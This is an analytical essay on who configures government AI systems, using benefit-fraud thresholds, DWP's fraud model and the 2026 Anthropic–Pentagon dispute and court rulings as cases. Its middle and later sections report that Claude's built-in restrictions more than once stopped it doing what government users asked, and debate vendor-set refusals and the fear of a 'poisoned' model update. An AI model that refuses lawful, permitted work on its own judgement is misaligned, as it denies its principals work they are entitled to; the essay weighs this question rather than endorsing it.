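# Democratic accountability for military and economic AI decisions: who sets the rules inside the systems, and how deliberation could replace vendors' private choices

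## What is decided when an AI system is configured, and by whom?

Governments use AI to help choose military targets, plan operations, look for fraud in benefit claims and find spending to cut. Some of these systems are statistical models that give each case a score. Others are large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Staff use these to summarise reports or search records. Most of the systems governments use are decision-support systems, which rank, recommend or summarise for a human who formally makes the decision.

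An AI system's configuration is all the settings that determine how it behaves in use: the choices made in training, the standing instructions it runs under, what it refuses, its thresholds, the data it draws on, which version is running and when that version changes. A public body seldom chooses all of these, because it seldom builds the system. Johnson, Eslami and colleagues (2024) note in a study of purchasing by US cities that most AI tools in government come from outside suppliers through public procurement. The vendor is the company that supplies the model or the platform built around it, and an integrator often works between the vendor and the agency. In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) use "integrators" for the project managers, lawyers, systems engineers and interface specialists who fit a military AI system into existing technology and decision-making.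 They observe that public debate focuses on developers and users and mostly overlooks these people.

A setting in an AI system can determine whose benefit payment stops or which building appears on a list of targets. The people who choose that setting may hold no public office, and the contract that lets them choose it may be confidential.

### The layers of configuration

The first decisions are made in training, when the builders of a scoring model choose what it should predict, which past cases it learns from, which facts about a person it may use and how to measure success. By the time an agency buys the model, the vendor has already made those choices. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes how control is divided between vendor and buyer for software that colleges use to predict which students will drop out. The vendor controls the input features, the definition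 of the outcome, the training data, the target that the model optimises and its internal parameters. Contracts generally bar the college from inspecting or changing the model.

Configuration choices can look like plain engineering until a system is used on people its builders did not have in mind. In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) describe how the US Department of Agriculture used a model to search food-stamp transactions for signs of fraud, and in 2002 barred several grocery shops serving mainly Muslim East African communities from the programme. The signs included large purchases minutes apart and totals in whole dollars. But the shops' customers often came in groups of two or three, made few trips because they lacked transport, and ordered halal meat by the dollar rather than the pound. The model was built on the assumption that fraud looks the same in every community.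 Mulligan and Bamberger argue that choosing between one model for everybody and separate models for different groups is a policy decision.

Training a language model settles wider questions, including how the model weighs conflicting requests, what it treats as harmful, and how it handles contested political subjects. Anthropic trains its model, Claude, towards the values that Askell and Carlsmith set out in *Claude's Constitution*, which is public. Anthropic may also use narrower guidelines in training without publishing them widely, and some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution, so a public body that buys one of those models cannot assume that the published text describes it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a comparable document called the Model Spec. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the choices behind that document as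 "inherently value-laden". Any OpenAI employee may propose a change, the company takes feedback from the public, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text.

Governments can influence how vendors configure AI systems by setting conditions on what they buy. In December 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) sent federal agencies a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which requires the language models they buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts them. The office also told agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). So an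 agency has to judge neutrality from the vendor's documents and the model's answers.

After a model is trained, the customer adds standing instructions, which are attached to every session and are usually invisible to the person at the keyboard. They might tell the model to assist caseworkers, cite the regulation and not recommend a refusal. An integrator or the agency's own technical staff normally write them, within limits set by the vendor. OpenAI ranks instructions in a chain of command, with its own rules above those of developers (the customers who build products on the model) and developers above users. Developers and users can change defaults such as tone or level of detail, but they can't override hard rules, most of which are prohibitions. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model should obey users and developers unless an instruction falls into a category that requires a refusal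 or a safer answer.

Besides the refusals trained into the model, the vendor's usage policy limits what customers may do with it. The vendor enforces this policy by contract, technical limits or both. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to use the company's models for weapons targeting, battlefield management or suggesting whom to arrest. It permits their use for loans and public benefits if a qualified person reviews each recommendation and has the authority to change it. It waives the review for a short list of decisions that wholly favour the individual, which includes granting a public benefit but not approving a loan. Where the law permits, an agency may therefore grant a benefit in full on the model's recommendation alone, but a qualified person must review a refusal or a reduced award. A legislature might well choose the same rule, but in this case a company chose it and can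 revise it as it learns of new risks.

Anthropic's purchasing terms for US public bodies also require them to follow its usage policy. Its staff monitor for breaches and can throttle, suspend or end a customer's access. Government customers can negotiate the limits, which the company may tailor if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced an early round of such exceptions, which let selected agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis but kept the restrictions on weapons. Anthropic and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) later openly disputed whether a company should hold this power at all.

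Scoring models need a threshold, the score above which a person is treated differently, and the agency tends to have more say over this choice. In the case McConvey and colleagues describe, the college sets the threshold and decides what its advisers do about the students above or below it. In Mulligan and Bamberger's account, however, US agencies mostly had no input into a system's confidence thresholds or its balance between missed cases and false alarms. The two accounts are seven years apart and concern different institutions, and contracts vary. In both, the vendor decides what the score measures before the agency sees any scores.

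An agency that dislikes the results can then adjust only the output. McConvey and colleagues tested this approach on 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, using six methods for making a model's output fairer without altering the model itself. The methods moved errors from one group of students to another and did not consistently shrink the gaps between groups. Two of them favoured groups that were already better off, because the researchers' versions used group size to identify disadvantage. Some of this is mathematically unavoidable. In any system where groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, no method can equalise the reliability of the scores, the error rates and the share of people flagged all at once. The researchers simulated a vendor's restrictions on their own model, at one college, so the size of the effects may not carry over to other systems.

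The agency and the integrator mostly choose the data sources when they connect the system to records, databases or sensors. But the vendor may choose the population with which the model compares each case. Wisconsin judges, for example, used COMPAS in sentencing, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. When a defendant named Loomis challenged its use, his expert witness pointed out that the court did not know whether the tool compared him with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The state had not validated the tool on its own population, although a report had stressed the need to do so. The courts also could not establish how COMPAS took account of gender, and Mulligan and Bamberger conclude from the evidence that Wisconsin had left that decision to the vendor.

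Updates can change what was decided at any earlier layer. A vendor can retrain a model, replace it or rewrite its usage policy, and an agency that tested one version in spring may be running another by autumn unless its contract fixes the version. Published rules are also an imperfect guide to the version in service. OpenAI, for example, usually writes its Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead.

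### A threshold as a policy choice

The threshold is the simplest example of a technical setting that affects who is harmed. Suppose, for illustration, that an agency receives 1,000,000 benefit claims, of which 10,000 (1%) are fraudulent. A model scores every claim, and staff investigate each one that scores above the threshold. The agency can run the same model at either of two thresholds.

| | Setting A (low threshold) | Setting B (high threshold) |
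|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud caught | 90% | 60% |
| Share of honest claimants wrongly flagged | 5% | 0.5% |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Honest claims flagged | 49,500 | 4,950 |
| Chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent | 15% | 55% |

An official could truthfully say that Setting A catches 90% of fraud, or that about 85% of the people it flags are honest. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by ninety-nine to one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of honest claims produces far more flags than catching a large share of fraudulent ones.

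Moving from Setting B to Setting A catches 3,000 more frauds and flags 44,550 more honest claimants, roughly 15 for every extra fraud. Setting A is therefore better only if stopping one fraud is worth more than sparing 15 people a wrongful flag. This trade-off can be estimated in money. The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays advances to new claimants of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official record of its fraud software, reports 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, or about £570 each. If each fraud were worth that sum, and investigators stopped every one that reached them, Setting A would be worthwhile only if a wrongful flag cost less than about £38, counting staff time and the claimant's delay and distress together. A check that the claimant never notices might fall below that figure, but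 a week without money for food exceeds it.

The model does not determine this exchange rate, so someone has to choose it, and it is an open question who is entitled to. A data scientist at the vendor may have unknowingly set it by leaving a default in place, or a manager may have chosen it to match the number of investigators employed. A minister who has promised to cut fraud would lean towards A, and a claimants' organisation towards B. A legislature could cap the number of wrongful flags and leave the rest to the agency.

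Mulligan and Bamberger point out that US federal agencies must follow set procedures, including public participation, when they adopt policy, but that contracts and internal management are exempt. The US tax service has accordingly treated its predictive modelling as "internal enforcement policy" that needs no public feedback during development. On that reading, the decision whether to flag another 44,550 honest people could count as internal management and require no public participation.

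### How software shapes a decision that a person takes

In the example, a human investigator still decides every claim the software flags, but no others. Officials commonly cite this human decision as reassurance about government AI. Counsel's *Good decision making* reports that DWP has run a similar system on requests for advances since around 2022, with staff reviewing claimants who score above a threshold. To keep the score from swaying staff, DWP does not show them the risk rating or tell them that the model made the referral, and it mixes high-risk cases with cases from a random control group. The control group also lets DWP check the software, and by the department's figures the model finds fraud about three times as effectively as random selection. Reviewers cannot choose whom they review. Approved claimants whom the model flagged typically wait one day longer than those whose requests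 go through automatically.

In war the software can do more, because it helps produce the picture of the battlefield that officers act on, as Yilma Makonnen argues in *Epistemic Delegation* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). That picture is made up of maps, sensor readings, intelligence feeds and lists of possible targets. Military and intelligence staffs used to produce most of it, but private firms' software now does an increasing share of the work. Through what Makonnen calls epistemic delegation, states hand over part of the task of producing and interpreting the knowledge that military decisions depend on.

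The main example is Palantir, a US data-analysis company whose platform in Ukraine reportedly combines satellite images, drone feeds, radar, thermal imaging and ground reports into a single picture. Someone has to choose which streams to include and how much weight to give each. The platform then makes some information more prominent, so that one threat looks urgent and one course of action looks feasible before any officer has weighed them. Legislators, auditors and other outsiders may know that a system is in use but be unable to reconstruct why it ranked a target highly. Once a force has built its routines around the platform, removing it would weaken operations, which makes people reluctant to impose limits. If a strike goes wrong, the firm will not have fired and an officer will have exercised judgement, but the firm will have helped create the picture that made the strike seem reasonable.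 Makonnen warns that "human-in-the-loop" language can hide this problem unless rules specify who reviews the outputs, who may override them and how the system records disagreement.

The argument rests on reasoning and on press reports about Palantir. It does not measure how often officers depart from the software's suggestions, so it shows how the software can influence them but not how strongly it does. Human analysts also filter and rank, and Makonnen grants that a platform may keep better records than a fragmented intelligence process. But a commander can ask an analyst why one building is at the top of the list, and may be unable to find out how a firm's software ranked it if the method is a trade secret, which the law protects because its owner keeps it confidential.

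Mistakes are also harder to find in war than in a benefits office. DWP can compare its model with a random sample, but nobody can rerun history to learn whether a pre-emptive strike was necessary, as Müller and colleagues point out in their work on AI advice about whether to go to war. When results can't show that a setting is bad, people have to examine the setting itself.

### Accountability and deliberation

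Such scrutiny is usually called accountability, a word now used so loosely that it can cover almost anything good about government. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it precisely enough to check against a real arrangement. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official, an agency or a company, and the forum can be a court, an audit office, a minister or a parliament. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave parliament to press the minister. But some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only handing over information. Accountability is democratic when the forum is itself answerable to the public.

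In the choice between Settings A and B, if the vendor's staff picked the threshold, the actor is a company that answers chiefly to its customer, and the customer may not know there was anything to ask about. If the agency picked it, a parliamentary committee can summon the minister, but the committee must also first learn that someone made a choice. Bovens counts openness as one prerequisite of accountability but doesn't treat it as sufficient. OpenAI calls its Model Spec "a transparency and accountability tool", but by Bovens's test it provides only transparency. People can read it and send comments, but publication gives no outside body the power to make the company justify a rule or to impose a consequence for a bad one.

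Accountability concerns what an actor has already done. Deliberation normally comes before a decision, when people with different views reach a judgement by exchanging reasons and evidence. Polling, by contrast, counts opinions as they stand, and in bargaining the parties trade according to their strength. To deliberate about the fraud threshold, claimants, investigators and taxpayers would look at figures like those in the table and argue about the exchange rate before the system went live. A minister who then had to defend the outcome before parliament a year later would be giving an account. Bovens insists on keeping the two apart because consultation adds views to a decision without obliging anybody to justify the result.

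In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that closed circles of specialists often settle political disputes through technical settings, but that democratic control does not require the public to guide every engineering decision. Lay participants can rely on expert testimony, provided they hear from competing experts, since a single set of experts could capture the proceedings. The remaining problem is deciding which settings deserve this effort. Mulligan and Bamberger single out design choices that limit an agency's future discretion and choices of method that depend on values. The fraud threshold plainly qualifies, unlike the choice of programming language.

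### Control of the system, of the vendor and of the state

Arguments about whether government AI is "under control" often confuse three kinds of control. Human control of a system means that a person can review what it produces, change it and stop it. State control of a vendor means that the government can determine versions, limits and data even against the vendor's wishes. A state that keeps this power over policy, records and final approval has decision sovereignty. Public control of the state means that citizens can find out how their government uses AI and can change it. Bogiatzis-Gibbons sets three conditions for public control: the state's use of AI must be transparent, it must follow validly enacted law, and an authority independent of the executive must supervise it. He calls this "weak" democratic control, in contrast to a "strong" form that would also cover private AI and let the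 public ask whether AI belongs in a given field at all.

Any of these can exist without the others. When Anthropic requires a qualified person to review decisions on benefits, it secures human control of the system by imposing a condition on the state. The budget office's neutrality rules give the US government some control over vendors, but the executive wrote them, and they give the public no more power over the executive. Similarly, an "any lawful use" clause in a contract lets the government use a model for every purpose the law allows, whatever the vendor's usage policy says. This shifts power from the company to the state without giving the public more power over the state. If the law sets few limits and the company's policy was the main restraint, the public may end up with less protection than before.

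DWP's fraud model is a useful test because the department records no vendor or other third party as involved. A human makes every decision that follows a referral. Yet the department withholds the model's name, version, architecture and datasets, and even how often it is used, under an exemption in freedom-of-information law. It has a good reason to withhold some of this, since fraudsters could exploit the details. The department did publish a fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), for which it defined a "good" outcome itself. Its standard allows a group to come up for review more often than others if that group's referrals also prove correct more often.

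Some groups failed that test. The model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, but reviewers were no more likely to reject their requests. It also referred several age groups more often, and fewer of those referrals were correct. Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP could measure, because too few claimants flagged by the model answered the equality questionnaire. The department judged the concerns minimal, found it "reasonable and proportionate" to keep the model running, and promised to retrain it. The published results give a parliamentary committee something to question, which many vendors' customers cannot provide. But the department itself chose the objective, devised the fairness test, judged the results and decided on the remedy, and a claimant still cannot find out which version of the model scored the request.

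## Should a company, the executive or the legislature set the limits on military AI?

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) records no vendor behind its fraud model, so no company could object to how the department used it. The Pentagon buys its language models from companies, and in early 2026 Anthropic refused to lift two limits on how the US military could use Claude. The Pentagon then shut Anthropic out of its supply chain, and two federal courts reached opposite results on whether it could do so. Neither court had to decide who should set such limits, and Congress has passed no substantive rule on the question.

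### From contract to blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts the history, mostly from undisputed facts. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for classified work, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude also reached classified networks inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. It reportedly generated proposed targets there during the 2026 campaign in Iran (Tillipman, *Military AI Policy by Contract*, 2026).

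Anthropic had already relaxed its usage policy for the Pentagon. By January 2026 the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these prohibitions, because it could not see what the military typed into Claude, and it could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

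In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating over GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued mainly that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address.

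On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's request a general rule. In a strategy memo that prioritized speed, he ordered officials to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told the Pentagon to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk if it did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later remarked that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national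 security, while the second treated it as essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and within days the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

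Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, set out the Pentagon's reasons in four pages. He cited the refusal, Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and the risk that the company might alter its model during a war. He added that an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor used Claude in a military operation, though Amodei had since told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Michael also wrote that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later explained that its leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. On 4 March, the day after the determination, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

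### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. Congress passed section 3252 in 2010 to protect military systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act in 2018. The two laws' definitions of a supply-chain risk differ by a few words that proved important.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
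|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

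Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. By the time she ruled, the government had stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in service. It argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". Lin answered that many software suppliers pose the same risk, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new Claude model before using it. Anthropic differed from other suppliers because it had asked questions and argued in public. She concluded that the government had punished it for doing so, violating its First Amendment right to free speech.

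Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped a safeguard. Before using section 3252, the secretary must tell committees of Congress which milder measures he considered and why they were inadequate. Hegseth sent six identical letters that did not discuss this. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the ruling did block Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government had already conceded that no statute supported the order to contractors.

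In the D.C. Circuit case (No. 26-1049), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. They read "manipulate" as meaning to arrange, operate or control skilfully, with no bad motive required. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their conclusion that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it had no remote switch, but the judges replied that it shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon cannot stay on an old version for ever. The case therefore depended on updates, the layer of configuration that a customer controls least. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges also noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government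 users asked.

The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of examining every use of Claude by every contractor. It left the president and the secretary to balance the risks.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", to cover subversion by deceptive means but not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that, on the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, similarly objects that the ruling gives the government a way to coerce its suppliers. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) adds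 that the majority relied on a dictionary where the legislative record points to other threats. The text gives some support to the majority, because Congress put "maliciously" before one verb but not before "manipulate", and some to the dissent, because a list that opens with sabotage seems an unlikely place for a rule about licence terms.

Both rulings can stand because they apply different definitions. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech, where the courts drew opposite conclusions from the same events. The majority concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a term, not because of its speech. It reasoned that Anthropic had argued for limits since its founding, and that the Pentagon had given it a contract anyway and acted only after the refusal (reproduced in Reason's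 *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

Lin had considered and rejected that argument. Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years without complaint, and the record contains no mention of a supply-chain risk before the quarrel reached the press. The government had told her that it feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract said, so Anthropic could not have removed the risk by signing. The courts may have differed partly because Lin judged the exclusion together with a government-wide ban and a boycott, which are much harder to explain by a disputed contract term than a decision to stop using one supplier.

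The courts also differed over Anthropic's right to a hearing. Lin held that the company should have had one before the designation. The D.C. Circuit found it sufficient that the Pentagon had sent its reasons on 19 March, considered the company's reply and declined on 3 June to reverse its decision.

For now, the Pentagon and its contractors may not use Claude in defence work, while civilian agencies may. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which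 the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

### What other vendors accepted

Hours after Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. They had negotiated it in a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". According to Tillipman, the parts OpenAI disclosed permit any lawful use and refer to existing law and Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance and intelligence oversight. OpenAI says the agreement ties these references to the rules "as they exist today".

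Users organised a boycott, and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. On 2 March Altman published amendments under which the Pentagon may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons. OpenAI added that Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

OpenAI and Anthropic had similar concerns but gave the power to interpret the limits to different parties. Anthropic sought explicit prohibitions that it could enforce as the vendor, while OpenAI's limits depend on legal authorities that the Pentagon interprets. The word "intentionally" gives the Pentagon further discretion. If an analyst asks the system to map a foreign network and the answer includes profiles of Americans, the Pentagon can say that it never intended any surveillance of them, unless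 the contract defines surveillance to include such by-products.

OpenAI kept technical controls by running the model only in the cloud, with its own monitoring, security-cleared staff and filters that it can update. In principle, it can therefore block a use as it happens, which Anthropic could not do once Claude was on the Pentagon's systems. It is unclear whether OpenAI may block a lawful use. Altman told his staff that they do not get to make operational decisions, and said that the controls might annoy the government but that it would tolerate them to get good models.

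The evidence for Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is indirect. Hegseth's order applies to every Pentagon contract for AI services, so both companies would have to accept the clause to win or keep such work. *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that xAI's model, Grok, already runs across classified Pentagon networks. Altman predicted that at least one rival, presumably xAI, would offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted, but he was guessing about a competitor's contract.

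The clause may also spread beyond the military. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a similar term that would stop AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of a vendor's discretionary policies. An agency might then no longer have to follow Anthropic's rule that a qualified person must review a decision to deny a benefit, unless the law also required that review.

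### A company's freedom to refuse

A company may ordinarily decline to sell, or sell on conditions, and a buyer who dislikes the conditions can go elsewhere. Rozenshtein and Thayer (2026), the latter in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, both concede this to Anthropic, although Thayer filed a brief for the government. Anthropic also claims that its limits reflect what it has learned from studying how its models behave and fail. If both claims are right, a refusal is legitimate as long as the government can still buy from another supplier.

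The argument from a vendor's technical knowledge supports one of Anthropic's limits better than the other. Whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer is partly a technical question, so a vendor's tests are evidence, and the limit ought to lapse when the models pass such tests. The Pentagon also runs its own tests, so it need not take the vendor's word. The limit on surveillance depends less on technical knowledge. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, but its main objection was that the law is out of date, and its engineers have no special authority on how closely the state may watch its citizens.

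When the government can buy elsewhere, a company has no veto, but its limit doesn't bind the government either. Rozenshtein argued a week before OpenAI signed that if Anthropic held firm, the Pentagon would get unconstrained AI from another supplier. The limit does bind when the government has no alternative, and then a private company is deciding what the military may do. In March 2026 the Pentagon may have been less able to switch suppliers than Hegseth suggested. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would have used government powers to keep it if Anthropic had told them to stop using it. Anthropic had, however, offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to control operations.

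The refusal still had an indirect effect, because it made the negotiation public, and public pressure then led OpenAI to change its terms within days. Lin treated Amodei's statements as a contribution to debate over the proper limits on government use of AI, while the government saw only a dispute about one contract. But publicly raising concerns does not make a company accountable for the limits it chooses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions in the same negotiations, and no forum of the kind Bovens describes could ask why it dropped those and kept the remaining two.

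### The executive's claim to command

Hegseth answered that the president and the American people decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". His language was abusive, but there is a serious argument for his position. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. When a vendor limits how soldiers may use a tool, it takes part of a military decision away from people accountable to voters. Since the law already restricts what the president may order, on this view the vendor should supply the tool and leave its lawful use to the government.

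Rozenshtein, who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argues that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then choose the jet's missions. He asks readers who sympathise with Anthropic to imagine a different president in 2029, who, he argues, should be able to drop an AI vendor that refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement.

The comparison with an aircraft fits the rest of a model's configuration less well. Lockheed Martin can build an F-35 without taking a position on which missions are acceptable, but the builder of a language model cannot avoid such judgements in training. An "any lawful use" clause removes the usage policy but leaves those judgements with the vendor. The government seemed to recognise this in court, where its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", as Axios' *Government doubles down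 on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. Replacing Anthropic with OpenAI gives the Pentagon another company's training choices. To command its tools fully, a government would need control over training and updates as well as the right contract language.

The argument also depends on the law already setting adequate limits. Rozenshtein doubts that it does, because surveillance law is much older than software that can monitor millions of people at once. In the past, a shortage of analysts protected people as much as any statute did. A law that lets an agency read one person's public posts might also let it use a language model to read and cross-reference everybody's. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the intelligence statutes apply to the government whatever the terms of a contract. But the executive usually interprets them first, and in secret programmes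 often nobody else does so before the harm occurs.

Even if every step of the argument holds, it supports only the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier, which Lin and Rozenshtein both accept. Penalising a supplier for refusing requires a further argument. On that question, Thayer contends that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital vendor keeps control over lawful uses. This concern has some merit when Claude is part of another contractor's product and the Pentagon has no contract of its own to cancel. But Lin found that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules appear to provide ways to exclude a subcontractor.

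If the D.C. Circuit's ruling survives, the Pentagon will have a new advantage in negotiations with vendors, because a vendor's willingness to enforce a restriction the Pentagon doesn't want can itself count as a security risk.

### The case for a statute

Rozenshtein argues that Congress should make the rules. People reasonably disagree about how much automated surveillance is proper and whether autonomous weapons might sometimes reduce casualties, and in the American system the legislature should settle such disagreements. He also argues that only legislation stays in force when the supplier or the president changes. Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy, on what conditions, and what vendors must or must not build into them. It could also require public reports on how the systems are used.

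This seems right on legitimacy. A statute would also prevent competitors from undercutting a vendor that refuses a military use, because none of them could win business by offering the Pentagon something Congress had forbidden. A president also could not complain that unelected executives had written the rule.

A statute outlasts the contract and the minister, but officials still interpret it and can ignore its procedures. Rozenshtein believes that Congress designed both statutes in the Anthropic cases for foreign adversaries. Hegseth used them against an American company over its contract terms, and two of the three appeal judges agreed that he could use the newer one. Section 3252 also gives Congress a part in the process, and Lin found that Hegseth met this requirement in form only.

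Any statute can also become outdated. If "lawful" is a weak limit today because Congress wrote surveillance law before the technology existed, a law drafted around the models of 2026 could be a weak limit by 2030. Congress could guard against this by regulating effects, such as how many people an agency monitors, and by setting a date on which it must review the law.

Congress may do little. When Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026, it had imposed some reporting duties and governance structures but no rules on which military uses of AI to allow. Members have since tried to add such rules through defence bills. Rozenshtein argues that Congress ought to decide, but until it acts, the decision stays with the vendors and the executive.

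In that interval, letting a vendor refuse does limited damage to democratic control, provided the vendor hands over its work in an orderly way. The government can still choose another supplier, and the public learns that there is an issue to debate. This holds only while the Pentagon can replace the vendor without weakening forces in the field. When it cannot, a vote by the legislature is better than relying on the company's conscience or the secretary's reading of the law.

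### Contracts as public rules

In the meantime, the United States has what Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, calls "regulation by contract". Rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons increasingly come from agreements between the government and individual companies. A contract binds only those who sign it, and they can change it without a public hearing. The public learned of OpenAI's amendments from its chief executive's posts on social media.

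Her more practical objection is that contracts do little to stop a prohibited use. Under ordinary federal purchasing rules, a company that thinks the government has broken a term must usually keep working and claim compensation later. Many AI deals reportedly avoid those rules by using "other transaction" agreements, the type that Anthropic signed in July 2025. Under these, the company has only the remedies it negotiated. If an integrator supplies the model inside its own platform, the limits may be in a separate contract between the integrator and the developer, and the developer's agreement with the government may not determine how soldiers use the model.

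Ending the contract does not solve this, because the use the vendor objected to has already taken place by the time it withdraws, and in wartime the government may not let it withdraw at all. Tillipman thinks that technical controls such as OpenAI's may be the most meaningful protection on paper, because they can prevent a use, whereas a contract clause only gives grounds to object afterwards. But a control that blocks a lawful request conflicts with an "any lawful use" clause. Hegseth's instruction to choose models free of such constraints suggests that he expects the clause to override the control.

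Contracts have advantages that her criticism does not refute. OpenAI and the Pentagon wrote and then amended theirs in about a week, which no legislature could match. The parties to a contract can tailor a limit to the known failures of one model and drop it when a better model arrives. As long as Congress has no substantive rules of its own, a contract may also contain the only written limit beyond general law.

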